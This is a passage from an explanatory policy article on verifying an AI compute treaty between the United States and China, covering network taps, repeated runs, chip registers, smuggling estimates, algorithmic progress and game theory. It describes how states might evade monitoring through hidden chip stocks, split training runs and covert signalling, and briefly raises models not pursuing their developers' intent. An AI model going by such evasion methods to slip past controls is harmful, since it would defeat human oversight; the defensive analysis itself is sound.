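The study covers uses of thousands of chips over several months, but the MIRI draft would also prohibit much smaller uses. Two thousand H100s running for two months would do about ten times as much computation as the draft allows in one run. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner.

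### From a declaration to a repeated run

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper by Cankaya of MIRI, describes how the technical part could work between two governments that do not trust each other's chips. Cankaya presents the paper as a draft for others to correct.

Suppose that American inspectors are checking a Chinese data centre that runs a chatbot. The Chinese operator declares which models and software it uses, and keeps a log that matches each stretch of network traffic to a job. Customers' questions and the chatbot's answers travel through an optical fibre. At the boundary of the monitored chips, an American network tap copies the traffic in both directions and turns each batch into a hash, as a government could do with its chip register, without interpreting the data. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps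 the data.

The hashes commit the operator to a record before anyone knows which parts the inspectors will check. In a simplified example, the site does three jobs overnight and the tap sends out the hashes 4e1c, 9b07 and d25a. (Real hashes are much longer.) In the morning an inspector rolls a die and asks about 9b07. If that job was part of a forbidden training run, the operator would like to hand over an innocent conversation instead, but that conversation would also have to produce 9b07. A typical hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody could find a suitable conversation by trial and error. Refusing to hand over anything would count as failing the check.

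The operator puts the requested data, the model and the settings used for the job into a sealed facility inside the data centre. Computers there confirm that the data match the hash, then rerun the job. If the model gives the same answer to the same question, the operator's account of the job is correct. Other software then checks whether the treaty allowed the job, for example by looking up the model on an approved list.

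If everything matches, the inspectors learn only which hashes passed. If the new answer differs from the recorded one, the operator may have lied about the job or there may have been a technical fault, so the two sides would have to investigate.

The method can reveal hidden training because the chips have no other connection to the outside world. Declared work should explain everything that leaves the site, and it would not explain a secretly trained model. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a tap for this purpose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They say it would not directly prevent a hidden training run, only stop the results from getting out unnoticed. That is a serious limitation for a treaty that bans the run itself, because a state could train a forbidden model, keep it inside the data centre and start using it once it had expelled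 the inspectors.

As with spot checks for missing chips, a small random sample would be enough. If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed is the same whether the site produces a million records or a trillion.

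Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a site with 200,000 chips serving customers would exchange about 600 gigabits of data a second with the outside world, or roughly 6.5 petabytes a day. If the operator tried to send out a two-terabyte model in one day, it would make up about 0.03% of that day's traffic, and 10,000 random checks would have about a 95% chance of hitting part of it. Sending it more slowly would not lower that chance if inspectors kept checking at the same rate.

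This calculation assumes that every check gives the right answer. If one check in 100,000 failed because of a harmless fault, a site running 10,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm every ten days, and 200 such sites would produce 20 a day. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every fault as cheating, but that a state would have little to fear if it could blame every failed check on a fault. The two sides would need to measure the normal error rate during a trial period and agree on how to investigate failed checks.

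Repeating a job proves only that the operator described it correctly. Somebody still has to decide whether an unfamiliar program is training or inference. The distinction can be unclear because developers increasingly train models on answers the models generated themselves, and generating those answers is inference. A list of approved models and programs would avoid most of these judgements, but developers would have to get approval for each new version.

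### How the operator keeps its secrets

The model weights would never leave the data centre, even in encrypted form. The inspecting state would receive hashes, and nobody can reconstruct a model from those. The weights would be in greater danger in the sealed facility, where foreign hardware would handle them.

Cankaya would put at least three small groups of computers there. The inspected state would trust one group, the inspecting state another, and a third party the last. All the groups would run the same check on the same data, and the result would leave the room only if their results matched. The operator would also get an exact copy of everything sent to the inspectors.

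That copy would come from an optical splitter, two glass fibres fused together so that light from one enters both. A splitter has no electronics that could hide anything, and both sides could examine it under a microscope. The taps would have splitters too. If an American tap sent out part of a Chinese model instead of a hash, the operator would notice, because it could calculate the correct hash from its own copy of the traffic. The Americans could rely on the tap because they had built it and were watching the cables.

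A rigged tap might still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its signals. To prevent this, the operator could convert the signals into electrical ones and resend them at its own pace. Another splitter would let the inspecting state confirm that the operator had not changed the hashes.

All this is easier than making a chip that both governments trust. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip by slightly changing how the factory treats its silicon, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would accept for inspecting nuclear weapons, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

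The sealed facility would still need fast AI chips to repeat the jobs, and perhaps nobody could confirm that those chips were trustworthy. Cankaya's solution is to give such a chip a job's input but not the recorded output. A much simpler device, which one side trusts, would compare the chip's output with the recorded one. The chip could not fake a match because it would not know the recorded output.

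Some information could also leak through radio waves or power lines. Cankaya thinks it realistic to keep such leaks below the order of kilobits a second, but not to stop them completely. At one kilobit a second, a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years to leak, but a megabyte of valuable code would take just over two hours. The sealed facility would need much stricter protection because it contains the inspecting state's own computers, and Cankaya writes that even a few bits could matter there. Such leaks would do less harm under Plan A, which would make the code public anyway.

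### Chip features, meters, links and switches

Security features in the chips could give the most precise record. Nvidia and other companies already sell processors that can protect data while working on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an additional "guarantee processor" inside a secure enclosure that could, among other things, count the FLOP that many AI chips perform together. This would suit the MIRI draft well, since it sets its limit in FLOP. But China would have to trust US-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. As with chip location checks, anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its reports. New hardware also takes years to design and install.

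Power meters and other analog sensors are easier to add to existing sites. Suppose a day's declared work should have used 200 megawatt-hours of electricity, and the meter shows 250. Either a fifth of the electricity went into undeclared work, or the declared work was less efficient than expected. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to estimate the most efficient use of a given group of chips. An operator might also arrange forbidden work so that its power use looked normal. MIRI concedes that such indirect methods are hard to protect against deliberate deception.

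Another option is to limit the speed of the links between chips. During training, groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, a full update is a terabyte, whereas a chatbot's answer is usually a few kilobytes. If each rack of servers could send only 10 megabytes a second, one uncompressed update would take about 28 hours. Inspectors could check the cables without learning anything about the models. The limit would hamper services that send a lot of data, such as video generators. It would also slow training but not prevent it, because developers can compress updates and send them less often.

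Inspectors could also require an operator to wipe its chips' memory from time to time, which would destroy a half-finished training run. They would fill the memory with random data and then ask for parts of it back, to check that nothing else was stored there. For a large group of chips, Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives.

Switching chips off is the simplest check. An inspector needs only a seal and a power meter to confirm that a server is not running, and learns no secrets. But it is expensive. In Cankaya's example, a group of 256 chips earns $100,000 a day by serving customers, so switching off 100,000 chips would cost their owner about $39 million a day. Switching chips off would make sense for those that nobody can monitor yet, and for short periods while inspectors install other equipment.

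A treaty could use different methods at different sites. Limits on links suit data centres that only run finished models, which need fewer fast connections. Taps and repeated runs are more useful where the treaty allows some training, because inspectors there need to know which training took place.

### Costs and readiness

Boundary taps are cheap because relatively little data crosses the boundary. In the research note on taps, Cankaya estimates a material cost of $885,000, even after allowing for a hundred times the estimated traffic of 600 gigabits a second. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost about $9.3 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, so by the note's estimate boundary taps would cost under 0.01% as much upfront as the data centre they monitor. That excludes the sealed facility, the guards and the shielding against leaks. Taps inside the data centre, where chips exchange far more data,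 would cost roughly 0.2–1.5% as much as the data centre.

Plan A estimates that the whole system would cost 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre, plus single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware, according to a summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. The percentage would come to between $9 million and $93 million at a site like Colossus 1. Supporters of a treaty produced all these figures, and nobody has yet built a complete system to test them. But even if the true cost were ten times the 1% figure, verification would add 10% to the cost of a data centre, about the most that Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept.

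Some of the parts already exist:

| Part | Built or tested | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | The German stock exchange has used 60 devices to record its traffic | A version tested against a hostile state |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | A prototype on a programmable network switch | A version with fixed circuits that is harder to tamper with |
| Sealed facility | Similar equipment for checking nuclear warheads | The AI version |
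| Exact repetition of a job | Inference with a model of four billion parameters | Training runs and frontier models |
| Memory wiping | Early experiments by Amodo Design, an engineering firm | A fast and complete method |
| Chip security features | Commercial versions | A version that both governments would trust |

*Introducing Plan A* says the necessary technology would take one to two years to get ready. Its author, Scott Alexander, has recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he knows the work but also has reason to be hopeful. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their boundary device in a few months. That would show that the device works when nobody is attacking it, but a treaty would need one that still works after an intelligence service has spent years studying it.

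One to two years seems plausible for taps and for checking inference, which mostly need engineering. It looks optimistic for the full system, since several items on Baker and colleagues' list are unsolved research problems. Friedman notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the essential systems do not exist yet.

Governments could start testing before they agree on a treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US officials and companies build a fully verifiable data centre, along with testbeds where others can try out equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its flaws. The team would control its own tests and have to publish failures. That would be a useful safeguard, because most of the people who now assess this equipment also want to build it.

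### Exact repetition

A computer does not always get the same result when it repeats an AI calculation. Chips round off numbers, so the result depends on the order in which they add them. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order can change with the type of chip, the software and the number of requests handled at once. A small difference can eventually change a word in the AI's answer.

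Cankaya argues that operators can solve this without slowing their systems down. If they record the chip type, software versions, how work is divided among chips and the number of requests in each batch, the sealed facility can reproduce the rounding exactly. The evidence is a test with Qwen3 4B, a small model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

A commenter on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the paper's version on the LessWrong forum, thinks this greatly understates the difficulty. The commenter argues that one unpredictable component anywhere in the software breaks the match, that some of the software belongs to companies that do not share their code, and that any update can undo the work of making it repeatable. They accept that one model's inference can be made repeatable, but call doing the same for every training run in a large fleet a "re-engineering nightmare".

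The objection is strongest for training, which involves more software and many more chips working together. But it may be too pessimistic even there, since two AI companies, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, reportedly use repeatable software for their own training runs. Thinking Machines is said to put the slowdown at about 5%. Inspectors could also accept nearly identical answers, which would be much easier for operators, but a cheat could then hide some information in the permitted differences.

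### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the weights secret. No foreign computer would need to handle the model, so the treaty could do without the sealed facility.

Producing a proof takes far more calculation than the work it checks. In one test, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, though it could do the pass itself in under a second. Cankaya argues that this is practical if inspectors ask for proofs of only a random sample. An operator that set aside 100 of its 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If they all passed, inspectors could be 95% confident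 that less than 0.028% of the requests had broken the rules.

A model a hundred times larger would need only ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs, if the computation per proof keeps growing as slowly as it did in the tests. This is a large extrapolation from a 13-billion-parameter model. Longer texts would also require more computation. Current proofs work with whole numbers, so they do not directly reproduce the rounding on AI chips.

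Training is harder to verify with zero-knowledge proofs than inference is. *Zero Knowledge Verification Frontier AI Training* acknowledges that recent studies consider such proofs impractical for the largest models, but attributes this to the usual approach rather than a basic limit. It proposes that developers commit to a training plan in advance, and that inspectors combine the proofs with observations of the network. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed facility, but a treaty should not depend on them yet.

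### Training spread over several sites

Close monitoring of large data centres gives cheats a reason to split a training run among smaller ones. If ten sites each did a tenth of a forbidden run, inspectors at any one of them might see only a run of permitted size. Inspectors would therefore have to combine the records from all declared sites and look for parts of the same run.

Boundary taps would help detect training split across sites, because the sites have to exchange updates that would pass through the taps. But newer training methods reduce how much data the sites need to exchange. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with similar results. Others have since trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 20 groups. It is not clear how well such methods would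 work for a frontier model, which might need thousands of groups.

At very large sites, taps between units of chips could miss a training run. Google connects more than 9,000 of its AI chips into a single unit, and Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one. Inspectors would then have to rely on taps at the site's boundary and on the links to its storage drives, where developers save their models during training.

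## What counting chips cannot show

Taps, meters and repeated runs work only on chips that inspectors have found. Smuggling gives some idea of how many they might miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. Those shares imply that China has about 9% of the world total, whereas the Paris Peace Forum puts it at 15%. Different dates and definitions may explain part of that gap of six percentage points, which is about twice the median estimate for smuggling.

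A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a dealer, so the researchers made one estimate for each stage. On the export side they listed twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The researchers reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered rates from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side they multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell, and got about 700,000. The final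 estimate combines the two.

Earlier estimates were lower but compatible. CNAS estimated about 103,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 through 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

If China signed the treaty, chips smuggled past American export controls could still be counted. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, and journalists found dozens of dealers offering them online. Beijing could order the owners to register them, and a smuggled H100 would then be listed like any other chip. But if Beijing wanted to keep some chips off the register, it would naturally choose smuggled ones, because no export record places them in China.

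The cases also show why sales records are not enough to locate chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. An inspector who relied on invoices would have assumed that all the chips were in South-East Asia. Comparing imports with a count on site exposed the gap, and treaty inspectors would make the same comparison everywhere. In another case, which Epoch AI lists as smuggling, a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to the site to make sure that the equipment was properly installed. Treaty inspectors would have to check more than that.

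### What a hidden stock could train

The earlier example of a 1.5% gap left 315,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for. The size of a training run on those chips would be:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. If a covert project achieved 35% of an H100's 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the result would be:

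315,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The project's training run would use nearly twice as much compute as the largest published estimate for a 2025 model, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. It would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two and a half hours. Even if makeshift cooling and slow connections cut utilisation to 20%, the run would still be slightly larger than Grok 4's. A register could therefore include 98.5% of the world's chips, the share that *Introducing Plan A* expects inspectors to find, and still miss enough chips to train a 2025 frontier model.

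The project would have trouble hiding all those chips in one place. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest data centres at the time, such as Anthropic's in Indiana, held about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden site of that size would draw nearly 400 megawatts, not counting cooling. The project would need more than 30 sites, each with its own staff and power supply, to keep every site below the 10,000 or so H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find.

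The AI Futures Project's main reply is that declared projects would have far more computing power. In one branch of its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and AI research uses roughly half of them, so the covert researchers have about 0.5% as much computing power as everyone else doing the same work. They also need chips for experiments to find which training methods are worth using at full scale. This is why the AI Futures Project expects a covert effort to take so long, even if the covert researchers learn a good deal from published research.

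The reply depends on the declared projects continuing to advance, as they do for most of Plan A. Under the MIRI draft, nobody else would be training frontier models, so a covert project could work slowly and still take the lead. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not only their share of the total. If 500,000 chips are enough to build superintelligence, they are enough however many chips others own. Supporters of Plan A have to argue that the declared projects would by then have AI good enough to find the covert one or defend against it. That may be true, but the ratio of chips does not prove it.

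### Better algorithms

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that figure changes little because it depends on physics. AI has no similarly stable threshold, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation.

Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of about three a year, taken from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. That study used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of about six, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated roughly 16 to 60.

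The MIRI analysis uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages in which developers improve a model's reasoning and behaviour. It draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute at the time. This measures how quickly others can catch up with an existing capability. Catching up is easier than leading because followers know what is possible and can often copy the method. The speed of catching up may also be the more relevant measure for a covert project.

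The higher figure probably overstates the improvement in training itself. Developers tune newer models to score highly on well-known tests, and some models do much more computation when they answer, which a count of training FLOP omits. But the lower figure leaves out most of the post-training methods behind recent progress, so a treaty's designers should plan for a range.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed for the same capability after two years | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in two years |
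|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1/9 | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 times | 1/36 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 16 times | 1/256 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 60 times | 1/3,600 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could, after two years, train a better model than DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B while staying within the limit in the MIRI draft, which was meant to rule out the training runs for those models. At the fastest rate, a permitted run would match one about seven times the size of Grok 4's. A treaty would probably slow this progress. Rahman, who corresponded with Scher and colleagues, assumes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that software would still improve by 50% a year under their agreement. At that pace, it would take more than five years to reach the factor of nine in the first row.

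The treaty could lower its thresholds as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years, and the reporting threshold of 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two. Many university laboratories and small companies would then have to register. Inspectors would also have to find chips that their owners had never needed to declare, so each reduction would require something like repeating the first inventory. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor the ordinary computers that the rules would eventually cover, and write that it would not be morally desirable to try.

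Scher and colleagues would restrict research instead, so that the thresholds could stay where they are. Inspectors would get some evidence of whether the restriction was working from approved medium-sized training runs, because an unfamiliar method in one of them would suggest forbidden research. But a researcher who kept a new method out of declared runs would leave no such evidence, and testing a promising idea may take only a few chips, or none at all. Enforcement would therefore depend on watching people, and Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to track researchers. They argue for accepting that risk because an uncontrolled race would be a greater threat to freedom, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people.

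*Additional research for Plan A* mentions a variant that would limit capability mainly by limiting compute instead of algorithms, and says it would be easier to enforce. This variant would leave fewer chips for a government to redirect to dangerous research if the rules broke down, but also fewer for useful work, including the alignment research that Plan A is supposed to allow time for.

A sudden breakthrough would be harder to plan for than steady progress. One reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a discussion on LessWrong, argues that new AI designs needing far less than frontier levels of compute have been rare. The record partly supports this, since the transformer improved efficiency by an estimated factor of about seven. That is less than two years of ordinary progress at a threefold gain per year, and far short of the two-hundredfold gap in the scenario. But people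 did the research during that period. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI systems could automate it, improvements in software alone might speed up so much that limits on hardware no longer mattered. Both treaty designs try to avoid this, MIRI's by stopping development before such systems exist and Plan A by keeping them in monitored data centres, but a covert project would be under neither restriction.

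An accurate count of China's chips would also show little about how well its researchers use them. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that DeepSeek became prominent with less time and compute than outsiders expected. It adds that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking China's progress in AI.

### Capability gained outside the main training run

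FLOP limits suit pre-training best, but developers now get much of a model's ability from later stages. In one of these, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour what worked. Generating the attempts is inference. According to Epoch AI, this took four times as much compute as updating the model in INTELLECT-2, a training project by the company Prime Intellect. An inspector who counted only the updates would have recorded a fifth of the total.

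A treaty can solve this by counting those attempts as training. The MIRI draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Ten rounds just below that limit would together use almost as much compute as the largest permitted pre-training run. Inspectors would therefore need a running total of the compute used to train each model and all its later versions.

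A developer can also leave the parameters alone and let the model do more calculation for each answer. It might reason at length, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem in 1% of attempts. If the operator can recognise a correct solution, for example because the program runs properly, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of getting one:

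1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A regulator who allowed the model ten attempts would see it succeed less than 10% of the time. Capability tests should therefore use a lot of inference, but no regulator could afford to test every model with as much as a large company or government might spend on one important problem.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement relies on capability continuing to come mainly from large training runs. They cite OpenAI's o-series, models that reason at length before answering, as an early sign that this may be changing. They think the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but could be inadequate if they delayed. Monitoring inference as strictly as training would be more intrusive, because it would affect everyone who uses AI, and it might still miss small deployments. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference,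 warns that many small sites together could do as much work as one frontier deployment without any of them attracting attention by its size.

The compute behind a strong model can also benefit someone who did none of it. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × parameters × tokens. With a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, fine-tuning an existing 70-billion-parameter model would take:

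6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is less than a twentieth of the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. The copy could gain abilities that took the first developer far more compute to produce, though it would not match the original in everything.

IFP recommends that the US government help companies prevent unauthorised distillation. Companies can look for customers who send suspiciously systematic questions, limit how many one account can ask, and hide the model's reasoning. Under the MIRI draft, distillation could spread existing capabilities, but developers would have no stronger models to copy. In Plan A the declared models keep improving, so a covert project could keep learning from them. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would also have companies retain no data from consumers' conversations. This would protect users but make it harder to notice a customer collecting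 answers to train a rival model. Companies would probably still have to keep some record of each account's usage.

### Distant sites and consumer devices

Chips in one training run normally exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Developers therefore put them in the same building, which makes frontier training sites visible to satellites, though both the practice and the visibility could change.

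Large companies may spread training across several sites because no single place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* found that a 10-gigawatt training run would be feasible, using the example of 23 large data centres connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Such a run would create little difficulty for a treaty, because every site would be large enough to find and inspectors could combine the sites' records.

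Training on many small sites over the ordinary internet would be a greater problem, but in December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models. The compute used in such runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to catch up this decade, because small developers would struggle to assemble enough chips. Spreading out the work also makes training less efficient. By a rough extrapolation, a run across 10,000 groups of chips would need about six times as much calculation as a concentrated one for the same result.

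Lagging behind the frontier is reassuring only if the treaty sets its limit near the frontier. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on its participants' computers. A network with that much computing power could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is about 4% of the estimate for Grok 4 but 20 times the MIRI draft's limit. Folding@home was a public project with a great many volunteers, so nobody could have run it in secret, but it shows that a treaty with a low limit is more exposed to such networks than one that limits only frontier training.

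Rahman, who works at MIRI, concludes that developers could undermine limits on compute by spreading out a training run, though at extra cost, and recommends chip registers, whistleblower programmes and inspections in response. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes a simpler trick in which a developer splits a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job. The companies could detect this more easily if they shared information, but they have commercial and legal reasons not to. A treaty could make them report to a common authority.

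Some critics think the whole approach will fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that a researcher named Mueller regards AI compute as "just distributed computing". In his view, governing it would require control over all such computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. It treats this as the strongest sceptical position and says that frontier training could become much harder to detect within a decade.

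The objection is stronger against monitoring sites than against accounting for chips. A training run spread across many sites needs more hardware than a concentrated one, and most AI chips still come from a handful of factories. Spreading out ten thousand missing chips makes them harder to find, but the count still falls ten thousand short of the factory's records. Mueller's point would apply fully if people could train dangerous models on hardware that no register covers.

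A count of AI chips misses phones, laptops and gaming computers. Plan A estimates that one frontier training run would need 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which rules out a secret effort for now. Small chips are also much less useful together than their combined speed suggests, because they have little memory and slow connections. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips.

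However, the estimate assumes today's algorithms. If the compute needed for today's frontier capability fell by a factor of three a year, the share of devices needed would drop from 5–10% to about 0.6–1.1% after two years and to 0.06–0.12% after four. Plan A's trigger is a doubling of consumer device production, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth. Better algorithms could create the same problem several years earlier, even if production did not grow, so a sensible trigger would also account for them.

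Plan A's tradable quotas would raise the price of ordinary computers. Its redesigned chips would avoid that, but replacing devices already in use would take years, and someone would have to show that owners could not undo the change. Astral Codex Ten argues that none of this amounts to a surveillance state, because officials would regulate or tax manufacturers rather than watch users. That seems fair as long as the rules apply only to manufacturers, but it would no longer hold if algorithms became efficient enough to make the devices already in people's homes dangerous.

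### Safety, intent and use

A complete record of every chip and calculation would still not show whether a model was safe. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Whether a run had to be reported therefore depended on the training data as well as the amount of calculation. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to decide which general-purpose models need safety evaluations. This is a sensible use of compute because regulators can measure it before the model exists, but the evaluation still has to establish what the model can do.

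Tests also have limits. Scher and colleagues point out that developers do not write a model's goals into it line by line, so nobody can say with certainty why it made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Inspectors could copy every parameter and confirm every FLOP without learning whether the model would pursue what its developers intended. This is a serious problem for Plan A, because the two governments have to judge whether each new generation of models is safe enough before they raise the ceiling.

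The judgement of the people who act on the monitoring may be the weakest part of the system. Plan A lists ways it could fail, including cases in which the monitoring works but people ignore the result. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials approve safety arguments because they want the project to succeed, or a leader goes ahead and dares the others to stop him. Some critics conclude that the plan can verify hardware but not conduct. Its supporters can reply that deterrence works even on dishonest leaders, as long as they fear losing their data centres. That addresses the leader who knowingly breaks the deal, but it does much less about an official who has convinced himself that an alarming test result is a fault in the test.

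Better rules would help a little. The two sides could agree before a test what result would stop a project, and give the decision to people who had not worked on it. Publishing the evidence, as Plan A proposes, would also make it more embarrassing to explain away a bad result. But no inspection could show in advance how a president would behave under pressure.

Intent is just as hard to infer from a count of chips. A government could train a model to find weaknesses in its own software and later use it to attack another country's. Both uses might involve the same model, data centre and amount of computation. Inspectors could confirm that the site was running an approved model and still not know whose software the model was examining, especially if customers' requests stayed private. A rule against such attacks would have to rely on the usual evidence of who carried them out.

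Some uses of AI need no data centre. Once a developer has finished a model, a drone or a missile can run a small version on its own chip, which would fall far below any reporting threshold. Checking what that chip did would mean letting a rival examine the weapon and its software. Harack and colleagues are otherwise fairly optimistic about verification, but they expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for such devices.

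## What would bring China in, and what the United States would give up

Inspectors and network taps are useful only if both governments want an agreement. Game theory offers a simple way to see when they would. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to build more capable AI and holding back. In each cell below, the first number is how the United States rates the outcome and the second is how China rates it. Higher numbers are better.

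| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This version is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country would most like to win alone. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back.

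Now suppose that any race brings a 50% chance that someone loses control of AI, an outcome worth 0 to both countries whoever caused it. That halves every number in the table except the 3s:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China does, but it still does better by racing if China races. This is an assurance game, in which each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that China will.

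Verification solves the assurance game because neither side wants to cheat if it has good evidence that the other is complying, and inspections can supply that evidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, the evidence isn't enough by itself, because racing is one point better for the United States even if it is sure that China is holding back. Inspections help there only if they make cheating less attractive. If inspectors catch an American violation early and China then starts racing too, the United States gets 2 points instead of 4. Cheating is then worse than honesty only if the chance of early detection is above 50%. In the earlier example of 200 declared sites, five rounds of visits would exceed that threshold if each visit to a violator had a 50% chance of exposing it, but not if the chance were 20%.

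The more a government wants to win, the more it must fear losing control before one game turns into the other. With the numbers above, the chance of losing control has to reach 25%. If a government rated winning alone at 10 instead of 4, the chance would have to reach 70%. Both governments also have to be afraid. If only China were, the United States would race anyway, and China would then do better by racing too.

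### What Beijing has said

Xi Jinping has often called for human control of AI. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that countries should set up monitoring, early-warning and emergency systems and "ensure that AI is always under human control" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). He also urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint that fits American export controls. In September he told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account (reported in Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The treaty's designers most fear that humans will lose control of AI, but Xi has not said that any model would be too capable to build.

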